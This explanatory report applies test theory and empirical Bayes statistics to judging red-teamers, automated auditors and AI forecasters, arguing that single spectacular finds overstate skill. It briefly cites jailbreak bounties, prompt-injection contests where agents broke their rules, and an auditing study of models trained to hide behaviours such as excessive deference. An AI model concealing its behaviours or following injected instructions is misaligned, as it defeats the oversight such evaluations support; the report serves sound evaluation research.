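# Why spectacular red-team finds and forecast hits can mislead about evaluator reliability

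## Skill, luck and what a single success can show

In AI safety, an evaluator is a person, team or program that looks for faults in AI systems or forecasts how AI will develop. Companies use evaluators' work to decide whether to release a model, and governments use it to write rules. Both have to judge which evaluators to trust, and often the most visible evidence is a single striking success, such as finding a severe flaw that nobody else found or predicting an unlikely event. Any such success comes from some mixture of skill and luck, and the public hears about it because it succeeded, while most failed attempts go unreported. So even when a success is excellent evidence about an AI system, it can be rather poor evidence of the evaluator's reliability.

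### Who the evaluators are and how they earn a reputation

Human red-teamers attack an AI system to discover how it can fail. Some are crowdworkers, others are licensed professionals or security specialists, and many safety researchers do similar work in their studies. Automated evaluators are programs, now usually built on language models, that probe another system and report the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. Forecasters assign probabilities to future events, such as whether a model will pass a certain exam by a certain date, or write longer scenarios that others can check later. In this report, a *find* is a confirmed flaw or harmful behaviour that an evaluator discovers, and a *hit* is an evaluator's forecast of an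 unlikely event that then happens.

Companies often pay human red-teamers by bounty, which rewards the rare success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that gets the model past its safeguards on all five of the test's biosafety questions. Partial wins could earn smaller awards at the company's discretion, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything the participants found. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the main reward to $50,000. It is sensible to pay for finding a flaw this way, but outsiders learn very little about how the other participants did or how often the winner had failed before. A contest that Anthropic ran in February 2025 gives an idea of how rare wins can be. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants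 held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams shared $55,000.

Automated evaluators more often earn their reputation on a leaderboard. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for programs that find and repair software bugs without human help. In the final, which lasted 142.7 hours, the winning system scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4. The competition analysis in *SoK* (2026) attributes most of the score gap to breakdowns rather than to differences in the ability to find bugs. Several systems failed under the load and scored little or nothing in the later phases.

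Forecasters depend more on press and word of mouth. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that sketched the next five years of AI. "He got it all right", Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, then added that this was not literally true. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, described the predictions as "frighteningly accurate", though Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". A reader who graded the essay item by item for *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) judged 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 entirely correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous and 7 wrong. That is an impressive record for an essay written before ChatGPT existed, although the grader spent only about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. Measured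 progress has so far been slower than Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027, predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put it at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and later raised that estimate to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

### Score, skill and noise

To separate the evaluator from the luck, it helps to borrow a simple model from the theory of psychological testing. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, apply it to forecasters, and it serves for red-teamers too:

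**observed score = skill + noise**

*Skill* here means the average result an evaluator would get over very many comparable tasks. *Noise* is the part of the score that comes from luck and would not repeat. Himmelstein and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of one-on-one basketball. If the same two players met again, the score would almost certainly differ, even though neither had become a better or worse player overall. Because nobody can observe skill directly, it has to be estimated from scores.

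Red-teaming scores can be very noisy because successes are rare. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), researchers offered 127 remote workers bounties for breaking the defences of three versions of a language-model system. Only about 0.2% of attempts against the best-defended version succeeded. The workers took on 268 tasks against that version and succeeded in 7.1% of them, or about 19, so at least 108 of the 127 workers had no success against it. Even if all the workers had been equally skilled, a few would still have succeeded and a large majority would not.

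In this model, a score is a fair estimate of skill only if the noise averages out to zero, a condition that real contests often break. Himmelstein and colleagues point out that it requires everyone to face the same questions, or a correction for difficulty. Forecasting questions get easier as the deadline approaches, so a forecaster who answers late has an advantage that is neither skill nor luck. Red-teamers' scores can similarly depend on their instructions. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which they changed only the attacking program's written brief. Briefs that included examples of harm were associated with a higher *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that produce harmful behaviour, and briefs that defined the harm were associated with a lower one. Two red-teamers may therefore get different scores only because their briefs differed.

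In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about comparisons between attack methods. If one method succeeds in 65% of attacks and another in 40%, the first did better on that occasion, but the claim that it is the better method is an inference to untried cases and needs its own support. Similarly, if a system crashed in the final of the bug-finding competition, one final can't show whether the cause was a fault that would bring it down every time, which would reflect its skill, or a freak event, which would be noise.

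*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores between evaluators that reflects skill, from 0 (all luck) to 1 (all skill). A coin-tossing contest has a reliability of 0, since the winner has no better chance than anyone else of winning the next one. Reliability depends on both the test and the group of evaluators. The same test can rank a mix of beginners and experts quite well but can hardly rank evaluators of nearly equal skill.

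*Selection* means choosing whom to look at by their scores, as a newspaper does when it profiles only the winner of a contest. It matters because of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme performers to score closer to the average on a second measurement. The ten best red-teamers in one bounty round, for example, will probably do less well as a group in the next, even if none of them has lost any ability. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, stress that this happens to any group picked for its extreme scores, and that people easily mistake the change for the effect of something done in between. Another medical article with the same title, *Regression to the mean* (2005), explains that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when the follow-up covers only those whom the first measurement picked out. Both conditions hold when a journalist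 checks on last year's star. The *winner's curse* is the same phenomenon as it affects the first score, where the top scorer's true value tends to be lower than its score.

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the *squared-error score*, also known as the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not.

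Even with a good scoring method, it takes many questions to separate skill from luck. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) imagines a match between a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and one who is always ten percentage points off. If every event's true probability is 50%, the worse forecaster still wins 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. MacKay himself won his mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup. By his rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 for it to be nearly certain that the best forecaster won. His margin over 64 matches was 0.002, and he concludes that he probably got lucky. He did much worse in later tournaments, but by then his rivals had started to use official football data, so the decline may not be due only to his luck fading.

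### The flaw and its finder

People who hear of a dramatic find tend to treat three questions as one: whether the find is real, whether the finder is skilled, and whether a system is safe when this finder examines it and reports nothing. The first is about a system, the second is about an evaluator, and answering the third requires knowing about both.

A single success can settle the first question, whether the system is capable of a harmful behaviour, once somebody else has reproduced it. This holds whether the finder got there by deep insight or by accident on the four-hundredth try, and the developer should fix the flaw in either case. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the remaining doubt is the chance that the procedure behind the find gives false positives.

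The second question is much harder to answer from one success. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one hidden behaviour each, such as deferring too readily to users, and to avoid admitting it. They then ran an automated investigator on each model 16 times. With ordinary chat tools, it identified the excessive deference in 17 of 64 runs. Someone who watched one of those 17 runs would have learned something true about the model but would probably have overrated the investigator, which missed the same behaviour in the other 47.

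Success with one kind of flaw is also a weak guide to success with another. The same investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it transcripts from a second auditing program, its results on animal welfare fell to 37 of 64 and its results on deference rose to 41. Which version looks more skilled therefore depends on which flaw the test contains. Forecasters' results can also vary by subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI the most. Their skill at geopolitics may still be real, because skill is defined by results on comparable problems, and forecasting AI progress may not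 be comparable to forecasting geopolitics.

A find shows that the evaluator can succeed at least sometimes, and it is stronger evidence of skill if many competent people searched the same system for as long and found nothing. But a large field also makes it likelier that somebody will succeed by luck, and a report of the find alone includes neither the number of people who tried nor the number of attempts the finder needed. Without those two numbers, it is hard to make a sensible estimate of what the same person would catch next time.

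### When the finder reports nothing

The third question comes up when an evaluator with a famous find examines a new system and reports no problems. The earlier find does not guarantee that the new system has none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions more generally that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when red teams have had limited access or resources. In *AuditBench*, every model had a planted flaw, but the investigator with ordinary chat tools failed to identify it in 64.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, the investigator still failed in 42%.

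Evaluators need a measured success rate to interpret a red-team campaign that finds nothing. Kaur argues that they should first try their procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability, and count how often they elicit it. They also need to know, at least roughly, how often the same procedure "succeeds" against an acceptable model. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one, which is strong evidence from a single trial. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish the resulting success rate.

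A clean result still has some value. Kaur considers a test of 520 independent prompts used to decide between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Both zero harmful outputs and one harmful output favour the lower rate, since a 1% rate would produce about five on average, but zero is stronger evidence by a factor of about 1.4. When harms are rare, however, a clean result is weak evidence of safety. A system that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of getting through the same 520 prompts without a fault.

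*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) comes closer to providing the evidence needed to judge an evaluator's reliability. Researchers planted flaws in 24 programs that predict patients' outcomes and ran an automated auditor three times on each. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Because the three runs on a program always agreed, the repeats added no independent evidence. The researchers therefore treated the result as 23 successes out of 24, which gives a plausible range of 80% to 99% for the true rate. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the planted reversals, in which a risk factor's effect pointed the wrong way. A clean report from this auditor is therefore good evidence that a program has no flaws like the 23 it caught, but weaker evidence that it has no faint ones.

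## Why the top score overstates the winner

The winner of a contest is usually both more skilled and luckier than the average contestant. If skill and luck both vary in a fairly regular way, we can calculate how much of the winner's lead to expect from each. The split depends mainly on how reliable the scores are, and when they are noisy, luck can easily account for most of the lead.

### From a score to an estimate of skill

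Suppose again that an observed score is the sum of skill and noise, and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, sets out the model in this form for educational tests. Skill varies around the group's mean with a standard deviation of τ (tau). Noise averages zero, has a standard deviation of σ (sigma) and is unrelated to skill. The variance of a quantity is its standard deviation squared, and the variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the variance of the scores is τ² + σ². Reliability, the share of this variation that reflects skill, is therefore:

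**ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)**

Now consider an evaluator whose score, x, is well above the mean. This person might have a skill of exactly x and no luck either way, or a higher skill and bad luck, or a lower skill and good luck. Good luck is the likeliest explanation, because moderately skilled people are more common than extremely skilled ones. To find the exact balance, multiply the proportion of evaluators at each level of skill by the probability that someone at that level scores x. With two normal curves, the product is another normal curve. Its centre is an average of the group mean and the score, in which the mean has a weight of 1/τ² and the score a weight of 1/σ². After some rearranging, this becomes:

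**expected skill = mean + ρ × (x − mean)**

Psychometricians call this *Kelley's formula*. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that if reliability is 0, everyone's estimate is the group mean, and if it is 1, everyone's estimate is their own score. Between these extremes, an evaluator keeps a fraction ρ of their lead over the mean, and the rest of the lead is, on average, luck.

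This is consistent with the assumption that noise averages zero, which, as Brennan explains, holds only for groups that weren't selected by their scores. Good and bad luck cancel out across all evaluators, but not among those who scored x.

In this model, a winner's score needs no further correction for having come first. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) describes the average true value for a given score, which Kelley's formula calculates, as immune to selection bias. If everyone's noise is independent, the rivals' scores add no information about the winner's luck beyond the winner's own score. In simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), raw estimates were too high after selection, but estimates adjusted as in Kelley's formula were right on average at every selection threshold, as long as the researchers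 had assumed the correct mean and spread. Judging the winner still requires the rest of the field, because there is no other way to know the mean or the spread.

### A contest between 200 evaluators

Suppose 200 evaluators take the same test, and we measure their scores in standard deviations of skill, so that τ = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 1.5. The variance of the scores is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so their standard deviation is about 1.80 and their reliability is 1/3.25, or about 0.31.

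The largest of 200 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The top score will therefore be about 2.75 × 1.80 = 4.95 above the mean. By Kelley's formula, the winner's expected skill is 0.31 × 4.95, or about 1.5 above the mean. The other 3.4 points, or 69% of the winner's apparent lead, are luck. If the average score were 50 and skill had a standard deviation of 10, the winner would score nearly 100 but have a skill of about 65.

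An evaluator with a skill of 1.5 is still good, better than about 93% of the field, though a group of 200 normally includes a dozen or so people who are more skilled. The most skilled of the 200 has a skill of about 2.75. The standard deviation of skill around Kelley's estimate is τ√(1 − ρ), here 0.83, so a winner who scores 4.95 could plausibly have a skill anywhere from slightly below average to above 3.

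If the same people take an equivalent test a year later, the winner's skill is unchanged but their luck is independent of their luck on the first test. The winner's expected score is now 1.5, down from 4.95, and regression to the mean accounts for the whole drop. The winner's chance of coming first again is only a few per cent, though that is several times the 0.5% chance of a contestant picked at random.

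How much the overstatement matters depends on what somebody wants to do with the result. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate three gaps that are easy to confuse, and all of them appear in this example:

- The top score exceeds the winner's own skill by 3.4. A company that hires the winner and expects the same results again will be disappointed by this amount on average.
- The top score exceeds the best skill in the field by 2.2. This is the error of someone who takes the top score as a measure of what the best evaluators can do.
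- The best skill exceeds the winner's skill by 1.2. Decision theorists call this *regret*, and it is what the company loses by hiring the winner instead of the most skilled evaluator.

As Berman and colleagues show, the first gap is always the sum of the other two.

### How the overshoot grows with the field

The larger the field, the further above the mean the top score is likely to be. The average maximum of n normal draws is the sum of every possible value multiplied by the probability that one draw lands on it and the other n − 1 fall below it. This is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table applies these figures to the example, with the same skill and noise as before.

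| Evaluators | Best skill in the field | Top score | Winner's expected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.77 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.52 | 1.39 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 4.95 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.84 | 1.80 |

The overshoot, meaning the gap between the top score and the winner's skill, is about 1.9 with 10 evaluators, 3.1 with 100 and 4.0 with 1,000. A bigger contest tends to produce a better winner, but in this example each extra point of skill in the winner comes with 2.25 extra points of luck. The winner of a contest of 1,000 will score about 3 points higher than the winner of a contest of 10, but the expected difference in their skill is less than 1 point.

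Each tenfold increase in the field adds less to the expected top score than the one before. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, put the average maximum of 10,000 draws at 3.85, only 0.6 more than for 1,000. They also warn against a popular shortcut, √(2 log n), which gives 3.53 for 500 draws when the correct figure is 3.04. For a field of that size, the shortcut overestimates the luck to expect in the top score by about a sixth.

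On average, luck makes up 1 − ρ of the lead regardless of the size of the field, so the proportion is 69% in every row of the table. To reduce it, organisers need a more reliable test.

### Longer records

The most direct way to make a test more reliable is to give everyone more tasks. If each evaluator's record becomes m times longer and the score is an average over all the tasks, skill stays the same while the variance of the noise falls from σ² to σ²/m. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

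**reliability of the longer record = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

In the example, using nine times as many tasks reduces the noise variance from 2.25 to 0.25 and raises reliability from 0.31 to 1/1.25 = 0.8. With 200 evaluators, the top score falls from 4.95 to about 3.07, while the winner's expected skill rises from 1.52 to 2.46. The top score therefore overstates the winner's expected skill by 0.6 instead of 3.4.

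Raising reliability takes more and more tasks as it approaches 1. In this example it takes 2.25 times the original number of tasks to reach a reliability of 0.5, nine times to reach 0.8 and about 20 times to reach 0.9. If the contestants are all equally good, a longer test can't produce a better winner, but it still reduces the overshoot. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOTA or Luck?* that in that case the overshoot shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks halve it. They estimate that top scores on 14 AI benchmarks are inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

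Lewis stresses that the Spearman–Brown formula requires all parts of the test to measure the same skill and be equally noisy. The noise must also be independent from task to task, because adding tasks won't remove error that repeats.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found an error of this kind in benchmarks that use one language model to grade the answers of others. A judge may favor or disfavor a particular system, and adding questions doesn't average out this bias. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, Anand estimated that a single judge drawn from six current models could never reach a reliability of 0.8, however many questions it graded. When the pool also included three other judges, one of them deliberately weak, the ceiling fell to 0.6. Using several judges instead of one raised reliability. The ceiling also rose, to about 0.99, in a test where judges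 chose between pairs of answers instead of scoring each answer separately.

A similar problem could easily arise in red-teaming. If a single program decides which reported flaws count as real, and it favours one red-teamer's way of writing reports, that red-teamer's advantage will persist through a hundred tasks and look like skill. Adding graders may not improve reliability as much as expected, because they may share the same biases. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula to project the reliability of a panel of five AI judges, but treats the result as an upper bound because the judges are not interchangeable.

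Reliability depends on the group as well as the test, so applying a figure from one group to another can also mislead. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated an AI judge that made mistakes on 4.72% of its verdicts. The judge's accuracy stayed the same, but a standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Suppose the contest of 200 leads to an invitation-only final. If the finalists' skill has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, and the noise is still 1.5, reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.1. On average, 90% of the winner's lead over the other finalists is then luck.

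### The optimizer's curse

The same problem affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option is worse on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over many repetitions. They called this the optimizer's curse. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with independent estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

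Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not assume normal distributions. It compares the option with the highest estimate, the pick, to the option that is truly best. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The pick's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. For the best option, this excess averages zero because its estimate is unbiased and nobody chose the option for its estimate, so the pick's excess averages zero or more.

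The curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same noise as before. The decision-maker then chooses correctly 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects the original article's figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error. When the values are two standard deviations apart, the choice is right 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

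The top scorer can still be the right choice even if its score is too high. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is that the estimate is over-optimistic, not that the decision is bad. If all evaluators belong to one group and have equally noisy scores, Kelley's formula moves every score towards the same mean by the same proportion, so the order doesn't change and the winner is still the best choice. Berman and colleagues likewise found in simulations that choosing by uncorrected estimates minimised regret best, although those estimates were often poor at predicting how well the chosen option would perform.

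The order can change if evaluators come from groups with different averages. Suppose professional red-teamers average 1 and amateurs 0, and reliability is 0.31 within each group. A professional who scores 3 has an expected skill of about 1.6, while an amateur who scores 4 has an expected skill of about 1.2. The choice of group therefore matters, and it is sometimes contentious. Brennan points out that a person has as many different estimates as groups they belong to.

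Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior expectations about the option's value, and Kelley's formula is a simple way to do this. Brennan notes that the formula's estimates are too low on average for people whose skill is above the mean. In the contest of 200, the most skilled evaluator has a skill of about 2.75, but Kelley's formula would on average put it at only about 0.85. Raw scores don't have this bias, since each evaluator's score is right on average over many tests. Even so, Kelley's estimate is the better guide for an employer, who sees the scores but doesn't know which evaluator is exceptional. Among people with a given score, its errors average out, whereas high raw scores are too high on average.

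### What the calculation assumes

The figures for the contest of 200 depend on several assumptions, any of which may not hold in a real contest. One is that every evaluator's score is equally noisy. Evaluators with much shorter records than the others have noisier scores, so they are more likely to appear at the very top and the very bottom.

The model also assumes that each evaluator's noise is independent of the others'. Smith and Winkler show why this matters with an example of two equally valuable options, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and so that the chosen option disappoints. If the two errors are always the same, the chance of disappointment is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. In a red-teaming contest, an unusually weak target raises everyone's score, so it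 doesn't inflate the winner's lead. Negatively correlated errors make the overshoot worse. They may well occur when a bounty goes only to the first person to report a flaw, because one red-teamer's good luck is then another's bad luck.

Finally, Kelley's formula removes the same 69% from a lead of 10 points as from a lead of 2 because it assumes normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, make almost no correction when the winner is far ahead. They assume nothing about how skill is distributed, and they reason that luck is unlikely to have decided a contest with such a wide margin. For a runaway winner, Kelley's correction is too large if exceptional skill is more common than a normal curve allows, and too small if exceptional luck is.

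The formula also requires ρ, which in practice someone has to estimate from the scores. This is particularly hard when successes are as rare as they were against the best-defended system in *IH-Challenge*, because scores that are nearly all zero look nothing like a bell curve.

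## Estimating a red-teamer's skill from a few rare finds

When most counts are zero, statisticians replace the two bell curves with two other distributions, one for luck and one for skill. Together they give a simple estimate of how many finds a red-teamer will make next time.

Many red-team successes are not rare. In the contest reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants got AI agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times, about 31 each. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 8,648 successes by 464 participants, about 19 each. But against the most resistant model in that contest, only about 60 of roughly 12,000 attempts (0.5%) succeeded. Most models drew 130 to 160 participants, so this was probably less than one success for every two people. A statistical model of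 rare counts suits hard targets like this one.

### Luck and skill in rare counts

Suppose a red-teamer makes many attempts during a campaign, and each has a small, independent chance of producing a severe find. The number of finds then very nearly follows a *Poisson distribution*. Its only parameter is the rate, λ (lambda), which is the person's skill measured in finds per campaign. The probability of exactly k finds is:

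**P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!**

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. A red-teamer with a rate of 0.1 has a 90.5% chance of finding nothing, a 9% chance of one find and a 0.5% chance of two or more.

The rate varies from person to person, and the usual way to describe this variation is a *gamma distribution*. The proportion of people near each value of λ is then proportional to:

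**λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)**

The mean rate is a/b, and the standard deviation is the mean divided by √a. If a is large, everyone has nearly the same rate. If a is well below 1, most people have rates close to zero and a few have rates far above the average.

To estimate the rate of someone with k finds, multiply these two formulas together, just as Kelley's formula comes from multiplying two bell curves. Leaving out the factors that don't contain λ, the product is:

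**λ^(a + k − 1) × e^(−(b + 1)λ)**

This is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + 1 in place of b. Its mean is the estimate:

**expected finds in the next campaign = (a + k) / (b + 1)**

*An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (Robbins, 1956) gives the same result in different notation. The method is equivalent to starting each red-teamer with an imaginary record of a finds in b campaigns and adding their real record to it. After n real campaigns with k finds in total, the estimate is (a + k)/(b + n). The insurance textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) derives this formula for policyholders' claims and shows that it equals the actuaries' *credibility estimate*, a weighted average of the person's own record and the group's mean. Kelley's formula is the same kind of weighted average, and here the reliability of one campaign is 1/(b + 1).

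The formula treats all reported finds as real and all campaigns as equally long, but Feffer and colleagues found that red-team engagements last anywhere from thirty minutes to two weeks.

### A campaign with 1,000 red-teamers

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a campaign, with a = 0.5 and b = 5. The mean is 0.1 severe finds per person, or about 100 in total. Skill is very unequal. Half the people have rates below about 0.045, or one severe find in 22 campaigns, while the top 1% have rates above 0.66. The table shows how many people to expect with each number of finds, and how they will probably do in a second campaign.

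| Finds in this campaign | People | Expected finds per person next time | Expected finds by the whole row next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 913 | 0.083 | 76 |
| 1 | 76 | 0.25 | 19 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.42 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.6 |

A single find triples the estimate of a red-teamer's skill, from 0.083 to 0.25 finds per campaign. This is still only a quarter of the one find per campaign that their record suggests at face value. The reliability of one campaign is 1/6, so the estimate counts only a sixth of the person's 0.9 lead over the mean.

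The chance of finding nothing in the next campaign is 79% for a person with one find and 58% even for the top red-teamer, who has three.

The estimates are also quite uncertain. For someone with one find, 95% of the probability lies between rates of 0.02 and 0.78, a range that includes people far below the average and some of the best in the field. For the person with three finds, the range is 0.14 to 1.33. Writing off everyone who found nothing would be just as wrong, because about 44% of the most skilled 1% will find nothing in a given campaign.

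More campaigns narrow the range. If someone makes one find and then has four empty campaigns, the estimate falls to 1.5/10, or 0.15, whereas one find in each of five campaigns gives an estimate of 0.55. When the number of campaigns equals b, which is five here, a person's own record counts as much as the group's average.

### Where the next campaign's finds come from

About 76 of the next campaign's 100 finds will come from the 913 people who found nothing in this one. Individually, they are the least promising red-teamers, but their low rates are still above zero and there are many of them.

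The 76 also matches, as it should, the number of people who had exactly one find in this campaign. Someone with rate λ has a probability of e^(−λ) of finding nothing now and will make λ finds on average next time. The product, λe^(−λ), is also the Poisson probability of making exactly one find now. Summing over everyone, the people with no finds now will make about as many finds next time as there are people with one find now. This holds even if the rates don't follow a gamma distribution, as long as each person's rate stays the same.

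*Poisson empirical Bayes estimation of sums of random variables via minimum-distance methods* (Favaro, Fortini and Jana, 2026) studies a more general version, using Robbins's example of motorists and their accidents. Applied to red-teamers, it implies that people who made at most one find this time will together make about as many finds next time as people with one or two finds made this time. In the red-team example, that is 76 + 20, or 96 of about 100 finds.

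People with no finds so far will make roughly the same share of the next finds as one-time finders made of the current ones. When finds are rare, few people make more than one, so this share is large. It can be very small where repeats are common. Efron and Hastie, in the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes*, apply the same reasoning to Shakespeare. His known works total 884,647 words, including 14,376 that he used only once, so words he had not used before should make up only about 1.6% of a newly discovered text.

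An organiser who invited back only the 87 people with finds would get less than a quarter of the finds expected from inviting everyone back. But those 87 would average 0.27 finds each, more than three times as many as the others, so they are the right people to invite if there is room for only 87.

### Robbins's formula

To use (a + k)/(b + 1), someone has to assume that skill follows a gamma distribution and then work out a and b. Robbins found a way to avoid both steps:

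**expected finds after k finds = (k + 1) × (number of people with k + 1 finds) / (number of people with k finds)**

Multiplying the Poisson probability of k finds by the rate λ gives k + 1 times the probability of k + 1 finds. The average rate among people with k finds is therefore k + 1 times the proportion of people with k + 1 finds, divided by the proportion with k. This holds for any distribution of skill, and an organiser can estimate both proportions by counting.

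For people with no finds in the example, the formula gives 1 × 76/913, or 0.083, the same as the gamma estimate. For people with one find, it gives 2 × 10/76, or 0.26, which is also close to the gamma estimate. For people with two finds, it gives 3 × 1/10, or 0.3, compared with 0.42 from the gamma model. For the star, who had three finds, it gives 4 × 0/1, or zero, because nobody had four. If one other person had happened to make four finds, the star's estimate would have been 4. The formula works well for the hundreds of people with few finds but fails for the star, whose skill people most want to know.

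Efron and Hastie show the same problem in one year of claims by 9,461 car insurance policyholders. For the 7,840 people who made no claims, Robbins's formula predicts 0.168 claims each next year, and a fitted gamma model predicts 0.164. For the 1,317 who made one claim, the predictions are 0.363 and 0.398. But for the four who made five claims, the formula predicts 6.00 and the gamma model 1.34. For people who made six claims, the formula's prediction drops to 1.75.

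An estimate that falls as the count rises can't be right, because under the Poisson model the true average rate always rises with the count. *Optimal empirical Bayes estimation for the Poisson model via minimum-distance methods* (Jana, Polyanskiy and Wu, 2022) explains this problem. In very large groups, no method can improve on Robbins's formula by much. For smaller groups, the paper recommends finding the distribution of rates whose predicted counts best match the observed counts, then using that distribution to estimate each person's rate. These estimates always rise with the count, and the method doesn't assume that the rates follow a gamma distribution.

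In groups about the size of a red-team contest, Robbins's formula can be much less accurate than methods that search for the best-fitting distribution of rates. *Quasi-Bayes empirical Bayes* (2024) reports simulations in which the formula had an average squared error of 11.3 with 100 people and 6.1 with 400. One of the distribution-fitting methods had errors of 2.0 and 1.7, close to the 1.8 and 1.6 that someone who knew the true distribution would have had. Robbins's formula is much safer for people with no finds, and *Predicting Future Random Events Based on Past Performance* recommends it particularly for them.

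A smoother method still leaves some uncertainty about the skill of the red-teamer with the most finds. In *Generalized Empirical Bayes Modeling via Frequentist Goodness of Fit*, four such methods applied to the insurance data predict between 0.32 and 0.40 claims for a person who made one, but between 1.80 and 5.24 for the single person who made seven. So few people have counts that high that the prediction depends heavily on what each method assumes about exceptional cases.

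Robbins's formula also uses only the counts. *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses* (2017) applied it to New York streets that the city had chosen for safety work. These streets had averaged 99 deaths a year, and the formula predicted 52 for the next year even without the work. The article argues that this corrects too much, because the formula too readily treats the chosen streets as comparable to all the others. As with Kelley's formula, the estimate depends on the choice of group.

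### When one find is strong evidence

How much a single find shows about someone's skill depends mainly on how widely skill varies within the group. In the gamma–Poisson model, the estimate for someone with one find is (a + 1)/a times the estimate for someone with none, regardless of b. The table keeps the mean at 0.1 finds per campaign and varies only the spread of skill.

| a | Standard deviation of skill, as a multiple of the mean | Estimate after no finds | Estimate after one find | Share of next finds from people with none |
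|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.050 | 0.55 | 47% |
| 0.02 | 7.1 | 0.017 | 0.85 | 16% |

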